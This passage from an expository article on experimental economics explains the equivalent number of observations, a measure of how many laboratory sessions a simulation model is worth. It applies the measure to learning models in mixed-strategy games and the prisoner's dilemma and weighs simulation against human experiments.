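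Agents fitted to human choices can simulate only the types of player that occur in the data, which is why Skaggs and Crandall's agents did not match their unusually aggressive recruits. A researcher who wants to know how a particular group of villagers would play can invite them to an experiment, but simulating them requires data on them or on people like them.

### How many sessions a model is worth

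The remaining premise concerns the size of the error. An experiment has an error too, because any one session can end far from the average for its design. Suppose that sessions of a design vary around their true average with variance S². A researcher runs *n* sessions and uses their mean to forecast one more session. The mean has a squared error of S²/*n* around the true average, and the new session has a variance of S² around it. The expected squared error of the forecast is therefore

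S² + S²/*n* = S²(1 + 1/*n*).

Now let M be the mean squared error of a model that forecasts the same session. The two forecasts are equally accurate when

S²(1 + 1/*n*) = M,

which gives

*n* = S²/(M − S²).

Erev and colleagues define the equivalent number of observations (ENO) as the number of sessions an experiment would need for its average to forecast as accurately as the model. Only a larger experiment would forecast better.

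The denominator M − S² is the model's squared distance from the true average, so the ENO is the square of the ratio of a session's typical distance from its design's average to the model's distance from that average. If sessions typically lie 14 percentage points from the average and the model misses it by 7, the ENO is (14/7)² = 4, and the model is worth 4 sessions. The ENO therefore depends on how much people vary as well as on the model. Groups in the Bonn experiment typically lay only about 5 points from the average for their game. A model that missed that average by 4 points would be worth fewer than two groups there, but about twelve sessions in a game where sessions typically lie 14 points from the average.

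Erev and colleagues applied the measure to 40 games. In each round, two players chose between two actions, and their choices determined the probability that one player rather than the other won 4 cents. The researchers drew these probabilities at random and kept only games with a single equilibrium, in which both players randomize. Each pair played one game for 500 rounds. Each of the first 30 games had one pair, and the researchers used these data to fit the models. The other ten games had nine pairs each and served as the test, in which the models forecast how often each player chose each action. The table gives the models' ENOs, counted in pairs of players.

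| Forecast | Rounds 1–100 | Rounds 401–500 | All 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Impulse-balance equilibrium | 4.7 | 31.1 | 6.8 |
| EWA | 7.0 | 15.4 | 8.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 37.4 | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| Normalized fictitious play | 7.1 | 107.1 | 13.6 |

Normalized fictitious play is a belief-learning rule whose agents respond less sharply to payoffs when payoffs vary more. In the first 100 rounds, observing one pair of players gave a better forecast than Nash equilibrium, and the reinforcement rule forecast as well as observing 37 pairs. EWA, which has the most parameters, fitted the first 30 games best but forecast the new games slightly worse than the simpler learning rules.

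Large ENOs are very imprecise because their denominator is close to zero. The 107 in the table comes from an error of 0.0387 and a variance of 0.0384. With an error of 0.0397, the ENO would have been 28. The results also apply only to this class of games. In the Bonn games, a reinforcement rule forecast average play worse than Nash equilibrium did.

*Measuring the usefulness of statistical models* (Azriel and Rinott, 2015) measures a model's value by how much data a richer reference model would need to predict equally well. This value depends on the sample used to fit the model. By their formula, a one-parameter model that is exactly right predicts as well as a two-parameter reference model fitted to twice as much data. If the simpler model is slightly wrong, its value stops growing at some point as the sample grows, and the reference model eventually predicts better.

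### An estimate for the prisoner's dilemma

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder did not calculate an ENO, so the estimate below is not theirs, but their published figures are enough for a rough one. For the second halves of sessions, their agents' mean squared error was 0.0220 and the variance between sessions of the same design was 0.0196. The ENO is therefore

0.0196 / (0.0220 − 0.0196) = 8.2,

or about eight sessions. The same calculation gives 3.4 sessions for the best machine-learning method, 2.3 for a regression on Delta-RD and 0.4 for a constant.

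The ENO estimate is sensitive to sampling error. The error of 0.0220 has a standard error of 0.0026, which is larger than the denominator of the ENO formula. If the true error is one standard error higher, the ENO is 3.9. If it is one standard error lower, it is smaller than the variance and the formula gives a negative number. Erev and colleagues treat such cases as an ENO too high to estimate from the sample.

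Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder also calculated the variance only from designs with at least two sessions, but the error from all sessions. They treated sessions from different laboratories as the same design if the rescaled payoffs and δ matched, so the variance includes differences between laboratories. A researcher whose sessions all take place in one laboratory may see less variation, so the model would be worth fewer of those sessions. A real forecast would also be somewhat less accurate, because the agents received the actual lengths of the supergames.

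The figure of eight sessions also applies mainly to designs represented in the training data, which usually included the first halves of other sessions with the same design. For a range of Delta-RD absent from the training data, the error on whole sessions was 0.0177. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder do not report the variance between whole sessions. If that variance is close to 0.0138, the model's error on new sessions whose designs were mostly in the training data, the ENO for this new range is about 3.5. This estimate is even rougher than the first, but it suggests that the model is much less useful where a researcher would most like to use it.

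A researcher doesn't have to choose between the model and the data. Erev and colleagues show that, if the errors of the two forecasts are unrelated, the best combination after *m* sessions gives the model a weight of approximately

ENO / (ENO + *m*).

Suppose the ENO is 8, the agents forecast 40% cooperation, and three real sessions average 51%. The agents' forecast gets a weight of 8/11, or 73%, and the combined forecast is 43%, which is as accurate as the average of eleven sessions.

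### How accurate a simulation has to be

The accuracy a researcher needs depends on what the simulation is for. Someone with a hundred candidate designs and money to test ten can use agents to screen them, which only requires forecasts that put the designs in roughly the right order. Suppose the agents miss each design's average by 5 points, about what an ENO of 8 implies, and the misses are independent and normally distributed. The agents will rank two designs correctly 98% of the time if the true averages are 15 points apart, and 76% of the time if they are 5 points apart. Errors that affect all designs equally don't change the ranking. The experiments will reveal which designs the agents wrongly recommended but not which they wrongly rejected, so it makes sense to pick a few of the ten at random.

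Forecasting a number is more demanding, and the ENO is the right measure for it. Dal Bó and Fréchette ran three sessions of each design in 2011. Taken at face value, an ENO of 8 means the agents would forecast a further session of a familiar design better than a three-session experiment would. At the average payment of about $26 per person, eight sessions of 16 people cost about $3,300. This is affordable for one design but not for a hundred, so the case for simulation is stronger when a researcher needs forecasts for many designs.

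Neither a simulation nor an experiment with three sessions per design is accurate enough for small effects. The experiment's estimate of the difference in cooperation between two designs is typically off by 11 points, and the agents' forecast by 7. Running more sessions reduces the experiment's error, but simulating more sessions removes only the chance variation in the simulation, not the model's own error. A forecast from 10,000 simulated sessions can look precise and still be 5 points off.

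An average error can also hide a large failure. Suppose a model forecasts nine designs perfectly and misses the tenth by 15.5 points. Its average squared miss is the same as that of a model that misses all ten by 4.9 points, so both have an ENO of 8. But on the tenth design, the first model's forecast is worth less than one session. This may not matter to someone who needs an average over many designs, but the ENO would badly mislead someone who cares about that one design.

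A high ENO is little help in finding an effect that nobody foresaw. A simulation can surprise its builder when a simple rule for the agents has unexpected consequences. Wunder and colleagues found in this way that contributions fall when some players have many neighbours and others few. But agents cannot show a behaviour that their rule excludes, such as the reward scheme that one of Alsobay and colleagues' groups agreed on in its chat. An experiment with people is therefore needed when they might respond to a new rule of the game in a way that the old data do not contain.

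### Substitute or source of hypotheses

Researchers who build these simulations disagree about what to do with the results. Anufriev and colleagues write that simulations with individual evolutionary learning "could substitute or supplement" expensive experiments, and that researchers could use them before testing a new design in the laboratory or instead of doing so. They quote an early paper in which Arifovic and Ledyard compared the economics laboratory to a wind tunnel for testing aircraft. Wind tunnels are also expensive, and the idea was that a computer model could do some of the testing.

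The evidence supports using the agents for screening, but not as a replacement for experiments. The agents correctly ranked the versions of the guessing game by speed, which is what screening requires, but in the games with one number they forecast the guesses no better than a very simple rule did.

Wunder and colleagues treat a simulated result as a hypothesis to test in the next experiment. The data from that experiment improve the agents, and simulations with the improved agents produce further hypotheses. Wunder and colleagues call this a "hypothesis-testing loop", and they would address doubts about whether a model generalizes by running a suitable range of experiments. Treating simulated results as hypotheses is safer for new rules and for designs far from the data. It is too strict for a well-tested class of games, because a researcher who must confirm every simulated result with people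 saves no experiments.

Researchers can use the ENO to decide between the two views for a given class of games, but they must first run experiments to estimate it. Erev and colleagues needed ten games with nine pairs each. Once researchers have an estimate for a class, they can forecast the results of its other designs at almost no cost, so they save more money the more designs they want to forecast.

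With an ENO of 8, the agents' forecast of a familiar design's average is off by about 4.9 points. Running one real session of that design and combining it with the forecast reduces the error only to 4.7. A researcher with budget left for one session would probably learn more from a design where two well-fitting rules predict different results, or where the new feature is something the agents' rule leaves out.
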